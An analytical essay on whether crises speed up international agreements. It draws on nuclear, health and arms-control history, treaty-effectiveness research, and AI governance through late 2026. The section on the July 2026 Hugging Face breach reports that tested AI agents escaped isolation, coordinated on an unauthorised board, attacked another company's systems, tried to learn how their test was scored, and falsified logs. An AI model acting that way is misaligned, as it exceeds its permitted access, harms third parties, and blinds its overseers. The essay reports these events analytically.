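In October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. One message from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to President Kennedy took about twelve hours to arrive and be decoded. In June 1963, less than eight months after the crisis, the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the hotline. The agreement took effect on signature, with no need for ratification, and the link was working by the end of August. That July, American, British and Soviet negotiators completed the Partial Test Ban Treaty after ten days of talks in Moscow.

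The crisis probably made the two leaders more willing to compromise, but negotiators had been discussing a test ban since 1958. In August 1962, two months before the crisis, the United States and Britain presented two drafts. One banned all tests and required inspections on Soviet territory, while the other allowed underground tests and required no inspections. Even after the crisis, the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. The governments therefore agreed on a version of the second, easier draft, and the UN did not adopt a ban on all tests for another 33 years.

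Governments acted even faster after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told no other country until Swedish instruments detected the radiation two days later. Experts met in Vienna in July, and in September the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted a convention that requires states to notify other countries of nuclear accidents that could affect them. The convention entered into force in October, six months after the accident.

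The convention's drafters could build on guidelines that the IAEA had issued in 1985, and only three states had to join for it to enter into force. It also required little of governments, which might be embarrassed to report an accident but didn't have to close or rebuild any reactors. Agreeing on duties to keep the reactors themselves safe was much harder. The IAEA's members did not adopt a convention on reactor safety until 1994, eight years after Chernobyl, and it took two more years to enter into force.

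### The unfinished Pandemic Agreement

A severe crisis does not always produce a treaty quickly. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in its first two years. But governments opened talks on a Pandemic Agreement almost two years after WHO declared an emergency, and adopted the text only in May 2025.

States still can't ratify the WHO pandemic agreement. According to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, they first have to finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them. The central dispute, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, is over whether users can access the genetic sequences of pathogens anonymously. Developed countries want this, but it would mean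 that developing countries have to share the data without any guarantee of receiving the resulting vaccines.

The urgency has also faded. A few delegations told Ramakrishnan, who covered the September 2026 talks for the advocacy group Third World Network, that there was no reason to rush, given what was at stake (*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). In November, member states repeated their commitment to finish the annex by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Even if they do, 60 states will have to ratify the agreement before it enters into force, well over seven years after the pandemic began.

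Governments moved faster where they could change existing rules. In June 2024 they amended the International Health Regulations, WHO's rules on disease outbreaks. The amendments took effect in September 2025 for every member that hadn't rejected them, because silence counts as consent under the regulations. The Pandemic Agreement was slower partly because it was new and partly because it required states to share something valuable.

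### Drafting a treaty before an AI crisis

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) at Chatham House, a British policy institute, think a crisis may be the only realistic route to binding international rules on AI. They argue that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty, because it can regulate its own companies if it wants to, and that China can't accept outsiders inspecting confidential model weights. A financial collapse caused by AI, the misuse of autonomous weapons or the loss of control over an AI system might change what these governments will accept, but perhaps only briefly.

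They therefore want governments to prepare "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks. Diplomats would draft these in modules so that governments could choose the parts that fit the crisis. Diplomats would also agree in advance on "red lines" for unacceptable risks. Wilkinson and colleagues also recommend giving AI safety and security institutes, the public bodies that study AI risks, formal powers to respond to a crisis. Other proposals include procedures for shutting models down and back channels between rival governments and their experts.

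History supports much of this advice. The draft test ban of 1962 and the IAEA guidelines of 1985 saved negotiators time when the political situation changed. An existing institution also helped governments respond to the financial crisis of 2008. Less than seven months after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, they created the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system, by enlarging a forum that had existed since 1999.

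But a draft cannot settle the dispute that prevented agreement. Diplomats also had a draft of a comprehensive test ban ready in 1962, but even after the missile crisis, governments could not agree on the inspections it required. After an AI crisis, governments might quickly agree to report accidents or set up a hotline. Limits on training frontier models would be much harder to agree on, because inspectors would need access to data centres that states regard as vital to their security.

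Governments have also sometimes acted without a disaster. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons from orbit before any state had put one there. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the hole in the ozone layer, although the discovery of the hole in 1985 had alarmed governments. Wilkinson and colleagues allow for such cases, claiming only that international regimes have rarely come from foresight alone.

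### Crises that make matters worse

A crisis can also make governments less willing to cooperate. In May 1960, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane two weeks before a Paris summit where leaders hoped to make progress on a test ban, and the summit collapsed. Other shocks have accelerated a race. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, the United States responded by spending more on missiles and space technology. If a Chinese AI system caused a disaster in the United States, or the reverse, the harmed country might treat it as an attack or decide that it needed more powerful AI of its own. Wilkinson and colleagues say governments should prepare for the danger of blaming the wrong party.

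Governments can also write bad rules when they hurry. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council required every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism, but it didn't define terrorism. Human rights organisations have accused governments of using the resulting laws against political opponents. Hasty AI rules could similarly give governments surveillance powers that outlast the emergency. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that crises have not reliably produced good governance, and treat this as a reason to prepare better rules beforehand. Preparation would reduce the danger, but frightened governments could still ignore the safeguards in a draft.

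The greatest weakness of relying on a crisis is that it must be serious enough to change minds without being catastrophic. A small accident may not persuade anyone, a catastrophe of the kind Bostrom describes would leave little to protect, and nobody can plan for a crisis between the two. Preparing drafts would still be worthwhile if no such crisis came, because governments could also use them in talks that began without one.

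## Do international agreements change what states do?

Governments can quickly agree to do what they were going to do anyway, but such an agreement doesn't change what they do. For the same reason, a high rate of compliance with treaties doesn't necessarily mean that the treaties changed what states did. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that states generally comply with treaties, even without enforcement, but argue that this is often because states write treaties that require little more than they would have done without one.

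China and India may have made pledges under the Paris climate agreement that they could keep without changing course. The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *The Paris agreement got the logic of climate action all wrong* (2017) points out that China promised its emissions would peak around 2030, when forecasters expected them to peak anyway, and that India promised to improve its energy efficiency more slowly than it was already doing.

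### Separating a treaty's effect from its members' intentions

Suppose that 100 states could build a certain weapon and 40 of them intend to. A treaty then bans it. The 60 states with no plans to build it join, along with 10 of the 40, which give up their plans. All 70 members comply, while the 30 outsiders build the weapon. The treaty stopped only 10 states from building it, but anyone comparing members with outsiders might conclude that it stopped all 70.

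Researchers call this selection bias and disagree about how much it distorts their results. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), a reply to the political scientist Jana von Stein, argues that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them. The imaginary weapons ban does both, because it mostly attracts states that were already willing but also changes the behaviour of a few.

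Long-term trends can mislead researchers too. If a country's human rights score rises by one point every year, its average in the decade after it ratifies a treaty will be ten points higher than in the decade before, even if the treaty had no effect. In *Treaties and Human Rights* (2018), Chilton and Posner suggest that such trends may explain why some recent studies find that human rights improve after ratification.

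### What Hoffman and colleagues found

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest attempt to measure whether treaties work. The team looked for every quantitative study of the effects of treaties between more than two countries. They searched 11 databases and screened 24,096 records to find 224 studies, according to Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They then combined the results of 82 higher-quality studies in a meta-analysis.

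Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The team found no measurable overall effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Some treaties may have done harm. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman report that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, since they face few consequences for breaking them.

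Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were the only design choice associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated among fewer countries also seemed to do better, possibly because large groups weaken a text until everyone can accept it.

These findings would favour a small AI agreement with penalties over a universal declaration, but the method has several weaknesses. The team converted the effects to Z-statistics to compare outcomes as different as trade and child labour. A Z-statistic is normally the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. If a treaty raised trade by 2% with a standard error of 0.5 points, its Z-statistic would be 4. If another cut deaths in war by 20% with a standard error of 10 points,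 its Z-statistic would be 2, although its effect was ten times larger. Economists can observe trade between thousands of pairs of countries every year, but wars are rare. Trade treaties may therefore look more effective partly because the data are better.

The trade finding has independent support. *Does the WTO promote trade?*, a meta-analysis of 2,547 estimates from 71 papers, concludes that the World Trade Organization increases trade on average, although the estimates depend strongly on the researchers' methods.

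The lack of a measurable effect elsewhere is harder to interpret. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties either have not worked or have not been studied rigorously enough. Poirier told Nautilus that the analysis covered only 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence, and that these were not representative. The analysis also excluded agreements between two countries, and so left out the main nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, which may be the best precedents for an AI agreement between the United States and China.

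Studies found the largest effects when a treaty was signed, much smaller ones at ratification and none when it entered into force. Hoffman takes this as evidence that treaties work by spreading norms during the negotiations rather than through legal obligation. But selection bias could also explain the pattern, since governments may sign treaties when they have already decided to change.

The finding on enforcement is open to a similar doubt, since governments may accept penalties only in treaties they expect to obey. But it is more credible because in some cases the mechanism is clear. Barrett (2024) credits the success of the Montreal Protocol and of MARPOL, a treaty on pollution from ships, to enforcement through trade. Under MARPOL, ships must meet certain technical standards to enter members' ports. A shipowner who ignores them loses business, and loses more as more countries join.

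### Agreements without oversight or ratification

Most arms control agreements lack strong oversight, let alone penalties. Wan and colleagues, at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, sorted their 128 agreements into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body can check what states do. Below that, states report on themselves or only consult one another if they have concerns. Nearly 40% of the agreements have no oversight. The number of verified agreements surged in the 1990s, but a decade with none followed. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

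Wan and colleagues produced the analysis during a two-day research sprint, so it is preliminary. Counting agreements also gives a minor border arrangement the same weight as a treaty on nuclear missiles. And even in the decade without new verified agreements, inspectors continued to work under older ones.

In *Signed but Not Sealed*, a companion study from the same sprint, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues examined states that sign agreements but never ratify them. In their data, 33 states had signed the Arms Trade Treaty without ratifying it, although newer UN records list 25. They tested whether the gap between signing and ratification was larger for treaties with more verification, with dispute procedures, or with more than two parties, and found no statistically significant relationship. If anything, treaties with more demanding verification had slightly smaller gaps.

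This is weak evidence that strict inspections would not put states off an AI treaty, because states that dislike inspections can keep them out of the text or refuse to sign, and neither counts as a failure to ratify. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think the main obstacle is domestic politics, but they infer this from earlier research and individual cases. In the United States, for example, a treaty needs the support of two thirds of the Senate, which rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999. They also point out that AI companies, unlike armies, can move to countries with laxer rules.

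### Biological and chemical weapons

Without inspectors, a state can join a weapons treaty and secretly violate it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1975, has no system for verifying that states have given up the weapons it bans. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so the treaty required little change from it. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted this in 1992.

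The Chemical Weapons Convention created a permanent organisation, the OPCW, whose inspectors visit chemical plants and monitor the destruction of weapons. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, but the inspectors could not guarantee that the declarations were complete. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017. The other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, a mild penalty but a heavier one than the Soviet Union ever faced under the biological convention.

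Inspectors probably account for only part of the difference. The United States decided in the 1980s, before the treaty existed, to destroy most of its old chemical weapons. Chemical weapons are also easier to monitor than biological ones, because an army needs large quantities of them. A laboratory can grow a dangerous pathogen from a tiny sample, using the same equipment as a vaccine maker.

Governments tried to add inspections to the biological convention, but in 2001, after more than six years of talks, the United States rejected the draft. It argued that inspections would fail to catch cheats but could expose its biodefence work and its companies' trade secrets. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, which considers rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA, suggests that consensus on new obligations would still be difficult in today's geopolitical climate.

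### Why proving compliance can be dangerous

The American objection is an example of a wider problem. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom limit their weapons because inspections that would reveal cheating may also show a rival how to defeat them. Fear of secret cheating is not enough to explain this, they argue, because a state could prove its honesty by letting its rival look everywhere. An agreement therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

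Coe and Vaynman express the first requirement as an inequality. Leaving out a discount for later payoffs, a state complies if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret effort to build the weapon succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that monitors detect an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the benefit of a deal, which the state can lose by cheating. *G* is what the state gains from having the weapon rather than being punished, and *k* is the cost of trying to build it.

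Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and *k* is 1. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success, monitors must detect at least a third of unfinished efforts. If the chance of success rises to 20% and nothing else changes, they must detect at least 87.5%. Suppose also that inspections thorough enough to detect more than 60% would expose secrets that made the inspected state vulnerable to attack. A deal would then be possible in the slower case (10%) but not in the faster one (20%).

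Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction, but it was also trying to have Saddam Hussein overthrown. Saddam lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. When Iraq obstructed inspections of these places, American officials took it as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. But Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, seven years before the United States invaded.

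States have found it easier to limit weapons that outsiders can count. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies could see them under construction. They never agreed on limits for aircraft, since a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Britain opposed the inspections these limits would have needed, partly because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks of war material were.

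Better technology can ease the conflict between transparency and security. Spy satellites let the superpowers monitor missiles in fixed silos, and the two sides agreed on limits in the 1970s after similar talks had failed in 1964. Satellites couldn't track the mobile missiles covered by the INF Treaty of 1987, so that agreement needed inspectors. The United States first proposed letting them go anywhere at any time, but concluded it could not accept this on its own territory. Negotiators solved part of the problem with a sensor outside a missile factory. The sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

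But detecting a violation does not ensure a response. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence policy institute sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiations. The INF Treaty gives this some support, since the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking it in 2014 but did not withdraw until 2019. Wolfsthal (2020), in *Why Arms Control?*, defends verified agreements on the ground that they arguably kept the nuclear arms race from getting worse. This is a judgement, because nobody can observe how the Cold War would have gone without them.

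### Counting chips and inspecting software

A large data centre for frontier AI is hard to hide, but satellites can't show what its chips are doing, and the same building can serve a hospital or a military programme. Coe and Vaynman remark that warships should be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons, which suggests that states could agree more easily to limit the amount of computing hardware than to limit its use.

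A limit on hardware would also restrict harmless uses. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have made land and air forces easier to monitor by banning all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones, but the economic cost might have been too high. The limit would also weaken over time. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. If that continues, the same chips could do about ten times as much work after a year.

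Rules on training or using particular models would cost the economy less, but inspectors would have to look inside data centres, where they might see the weights of a company's best model or learn what an army uses AI for. States would most easily agree to inspections of commercial data centres that do no military work, just as the 2015 nuclear deal gave inspectors far more access to Iran's reactors than to its military bases. But a state that wanted to cheat could then move the forbidden work to a military site. AI has no established equivalent of the missile-factory sensor. Such a device would confirm that chips had stayed within agreed limits without exposing the model, and plans for verifying an AI agreement depend heavily on whether engineers can build one.

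## Has international AI governance kept pace since 2023?

Since 2023, governments have started holding AI summits, created a UN scientific panel and written one broad treaty, which is not yet in force. None of these limits what the leading developers may build. Over roughly the same period, the length of the software tasks that the best AI systems could complete grew more than 250-fold.

AI progress and governance can't be measured in the same unit, and rules need not double in strength whenever AI does. For example, a rule that companies must test their models before release can apply to weak and strong models alike. It is more useful to ask whether governments have moved from talks to agreements, and whether those agreements have changed what developers do.

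### The AI summits

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in declaring that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or accidental. They also supported a scientific report on AI risks led by Yoshua Bengio, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. Britain opened a government institute to test frontier models, and the United States soon did the same.

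At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary safety pledges. Safety received less attention at later summits. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation. Britain had called the first meeting the AI Safety Summit, but India named the fourth, in New Delhi in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit and devoted much of it to economic uses and wider access.

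No summit declaration is legally binding. The testing institutes are probably the most useful result, because their staff can find dangerous capabilities before a model's public release. But Chatham House points out that regulators mostly rely on developers' own reports or on access that companies grant voluntarily. A developer that expected its model to do badly could refuse to let the institutes test it.

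### A treaty with one ratification

On 17 May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. It commits its parties to keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. By October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. China has not signed. France, Germany and Italy take part only through the EU's signature, although a Council of Europe leaflet counts all the G7 members as signatories.

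Only the EU has ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament approved it by 455 votes to 101. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). The EU is not a member, so at least three member states still have to ratify. The wait has already lasted two and a half years, which is longer than the median of 1.8 years for the selected treaties compared earlier but shorter than the 4.4 years for environmental treaties in Mazzega's data.

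Even once in force, the convention would require little of frontier developers. It does not cover national defence, and each party can choose how to deal with private companies. Norway will apply the convention's principles to them directly, while Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". The EU will apply the convention through its AI Act, which it had already adopted, so the EU's ratification requires nothing new of companies that obey the Act. Downs and colleagues warned about this sort of undemanding agreement.

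### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI, and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance to discuss it. The panel released its first report about ten months later, on 1 July 2026, which was quick for an international scientific body. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change took almost two years from its first meeting, in November 1988, to its first assessment.

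The main warning in the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The panel also describes a version of Collingridge's dilemma, in which governments need evidence to make good rules but may get it too late to act. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said science cannot guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Stanciuc's *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules* (2026) reports that the panel thinks both the rules and the basic research that rule-makers need are lagging.

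The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, without the United States. The Secretary-General used it to announce his plans for capacity-building. The General Assembly had designed the dialogue to produce a co-chairs' summary rather than commitments, and had excluded military AI from the work of both bodies, so the forum with the widest membership can't deal with some of the most dangerous uses. The second dialogue will be in New York in May 2027.

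The UN has produced a shared account of the evidence and a place to discuss it. That could help later negotiations, since governments in the two-state game cooperate more easily when they agree that the risk is high. Neither has yet led to an agreement on what developers may do.

### Two ways of measuring capability

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task an AI can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models and fitted a curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is

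*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *p* is the chance that the model succeeds, *t* is the time a person needs, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is *h*, because its chance of success is one half when *t* equals *h*. If *h* is two hours and *k* is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon measures how hard a task is for people. AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster.

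The research organisation Epoch AI instead combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model, so a model scores higher for doing well on tests where other models do poorly. The scale is arbitrary, with an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score of 165 does not mean that a model is 10% more capable than GPT-5.

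The table shows both measures alongside the diplomatic calendar. The horizons up to August 2025 are from METR (2026), and the two later ones are from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). The index values are from Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| Date | Diplomatic event | AI model | 50% time horizon | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley summit | GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 125.8 |
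| May 2024 | Seoul summit, US–China talks in Geneva | GPT-4o | 5 minutes | – |
| Feb 2025 | Paris summit | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 142.3 (o1, Dec 2024) |
| Aug 2025 | UN creates panel and dialogue | GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 150 |
| Feb 2026 | New Delhi summit | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | – |
| May 2026 | EU ratifies AI convention | Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | – |
| Sep 2026 | US–China incident channel | GPT-6 Astra | no published figure | 167 |

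### From the UN's mandate to its first meeting

The UN took 314 days to get from the resolution of August 2025 to the opening of the Geneva dialogue. If the time horizon doubles every *D* days, it grows in that period by a factor of 2^(314/*D*). METR's data give three values for *D*, depending on the starting year:

| Trend since | Doubling time | Growth in 314 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.0-fold |
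| 2023 | 131 days | 5.3-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 11.5-fold |

The time horizon METR measured rose from 214 minutes for GPT-5 to at least 960 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which is at least 4.5 times as long. METR published the later result two months before the Geneva meeting. At its recent rate of 14 or 15 points a year, Epoch's index would rise 12 or 13 points in 314 days, more than the difference of about 8 points between o1 and GPT-5.

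Researchers disagree about which trend to trust. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, but forecasts a slowdown. A doubling time of 89 days would mean about seventeenfold growth a year. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%, and the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although the models hadn't changed.

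The individual figures are also uncertain. METR's range for GPT-5 ran from 117 to 480 minutes. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. In March 2026 it corrected an error that had affected its measurements. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the measure has become less precise as AI has improved.

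A horizon of 16 hours does not mean that AI can do two days of an experienced professional's work. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. The people it timed knew little about the project beforehand, like new employees. METR found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other fields, such as self-driving, but very different horizons.

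These doubts affect how large the gap is more than whether it exists. Even on the slowest trend, the length of tasks that the best AI systems could complete tripled between the UN's decision to hold the Geneva meeting and the meeting itself.

### The United States and China start talking

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Officials from both countries met in Geneva the following May. Participants told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that China naturally suspects a trap when Americans propose to limit a capability.

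Biden and Xi reached a narrow agreement in Peru in November 2024, affirming that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement didn't require either side to give up a weapon or admit an inspector. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but said it didn't seem particularly interested.

The Trump administration changed its mind in spring 2026. Anthropic had built Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses that it alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. Before Trump travelled to Beijing in May, American officials said the two governments had quietly discussed an emergency channel for AI.

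Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel and to speed up work on military crisis communications when Xi visited Washington in September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). CBS News reported no major breakthroughs, and Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the results might be close to the most the U.S.-China relationship could allow.

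The channel still needs rules on what to report. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told Voice of America that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then need a threshold for notifying each other. He thought one trigger might be an AI agent that gained unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. A low threshold could lead governments to reveal weaknesses to a rival, while a high one could delay warnings until the harm was done.

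### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should take part in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he called the agreement one of the trip's main achievements.

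Bessent's first statement covers every military decision, but his second covers only major operations, so under the second a drone could choose its own target in a smaller one. He also didn't explain what human involvement would require. An officer who approved a computer's list of targets after a few seconds' thought would be involved, but might have no real control.

Nobody can check these points against a text, because no written statement released after the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The Chinese account is compatible with Bessent's but less specific. Rediff (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Trump, Xi and Russia's President Putin did sign a joint declaration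 on strategic stability that day, according to Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026), so the leaders could put sensitive matters in writing when they wanted to.

Other decisions that autumn suggest the agreement requires little of the armed forces. On 30 September, the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, the UN talks on autonomous weapons ended without a mandate for a binding treaty. The Chinese army also wants AI to speed up its decisions, according to Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council. He supports clear limits because commanders under pressure could otherwise come to depend on a machine's recommendations.

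In his speech to the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" and said that the United States would not allow it, Interfax-Ukraine reports. But he also said that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and had agreed on some "joint guardrails", according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). These positions are consistent if Trump objects to global bodies but will accept a limited deal with one rival. He also said that "whoever wins SI wins". In the two-state game, a government that believes this will race unless it thinks a catastrophe is fairly likely.

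### New chip controls and the G20

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rule also covers data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said in an interview that Nvidia's H200 remains the most advanced AI chip Chinese companies may buy, according to Infobae's *Donald Trump y Xi Jinping acordaron mantener el control humano* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

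Export controls derailed the talks in Geneva in 2024. In 2026 Washington tightened them days before a summit, and the two leaders discussed AI anyway. This is limited evidence against the precondition claim, because they agreed on nothing that would require either of them to give up a technological advantage.

Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), though Realitatea notes that Trump has not said who will represent China. The agenda includes energy security, new technologies and cutting red tape. In July, Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* that, according to his sources, the United States had hollowed out the G20's agenda. New global rules on AI therefore seem unlikely in Miami, but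 the two leaders could still write down what they agreed in Shenzhen.

### Did the Hugging Face breach speed up the talks?

In July 2026, AI agents whose hacking skills OpenAI was testing escaped the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored. According to VOA, the agents also falsified logs to hide their actions.

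The breach may have prompted the agreement that followed ten weeks later, though this is not established. It was a real example of the kind of incident the channel is meant to handle, and it almost exactly matched Triolo's suggested trigger, an agent that enters computers without permission. It also happened in the country whose president had shown little interest in the subject a year earlier.

But the order of events does not show that the breach caused the agreement. Officials were discussing an emergency channel by May, two months before the breach, and the Los Angeles Times attributes their interest to Mythos. VOA cites the breach as an example of the danger but does not say that it influenced the negotiators. The September summit also gave both governments a deadline for having something to announce. The breach may have made officials more willing to agree, or to agree sooner, but showing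 this would require evidence such as drafts from before and after July or the negotiators' own accounts.

If Mythos did revive the talks, the case also counts against Chatham House's view that durable AI governance may emerge only in response to a crisis. Officials began talking after seeing what Mythos could do, before a disaster forced them to. But they agreed only to measures as undemanding as the 1963 hotline or the convention on reporting nuclear accidents, so the case doesn't show that a warning could persuade governments to accept limits on AI itself.

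The breach also shows that a channel can do little by itself. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not learn until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese hospital, American officials could not have explained the attack for at least a week, because nobody in the United States knew who was behind it. Beijing might have assumed it was deliberate. A working channel would still have let American officials deny ordering the attack and promise to investigate.

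### What developers have had to change

The EU's AI Act is the main case in which several governments together have changed what frontier developers must do. It binds companies that sell AI in any of the 27 member states, wherever the companies are based. But such rules can take years to arrive. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations, which France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken. By the time these rules began to apply in August 2025, METR estimated that GPT-5 could complete tasks about 60 times as long as those GPT-4 could.

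Most major AI companies have agreed to follow a voluntary code on how to comply with the Act. But enforcing the Act against them requires staff who understand the models, and Chatham House notes that the EU set aside only €1 billion to implement and enforce it. Chatham House also cites an industry estimate that large cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026, which is more than the EU's entire sum every day. The EU could pass the Act because its members had already accepted a common legislature and court, which the United States and China do not have between them.

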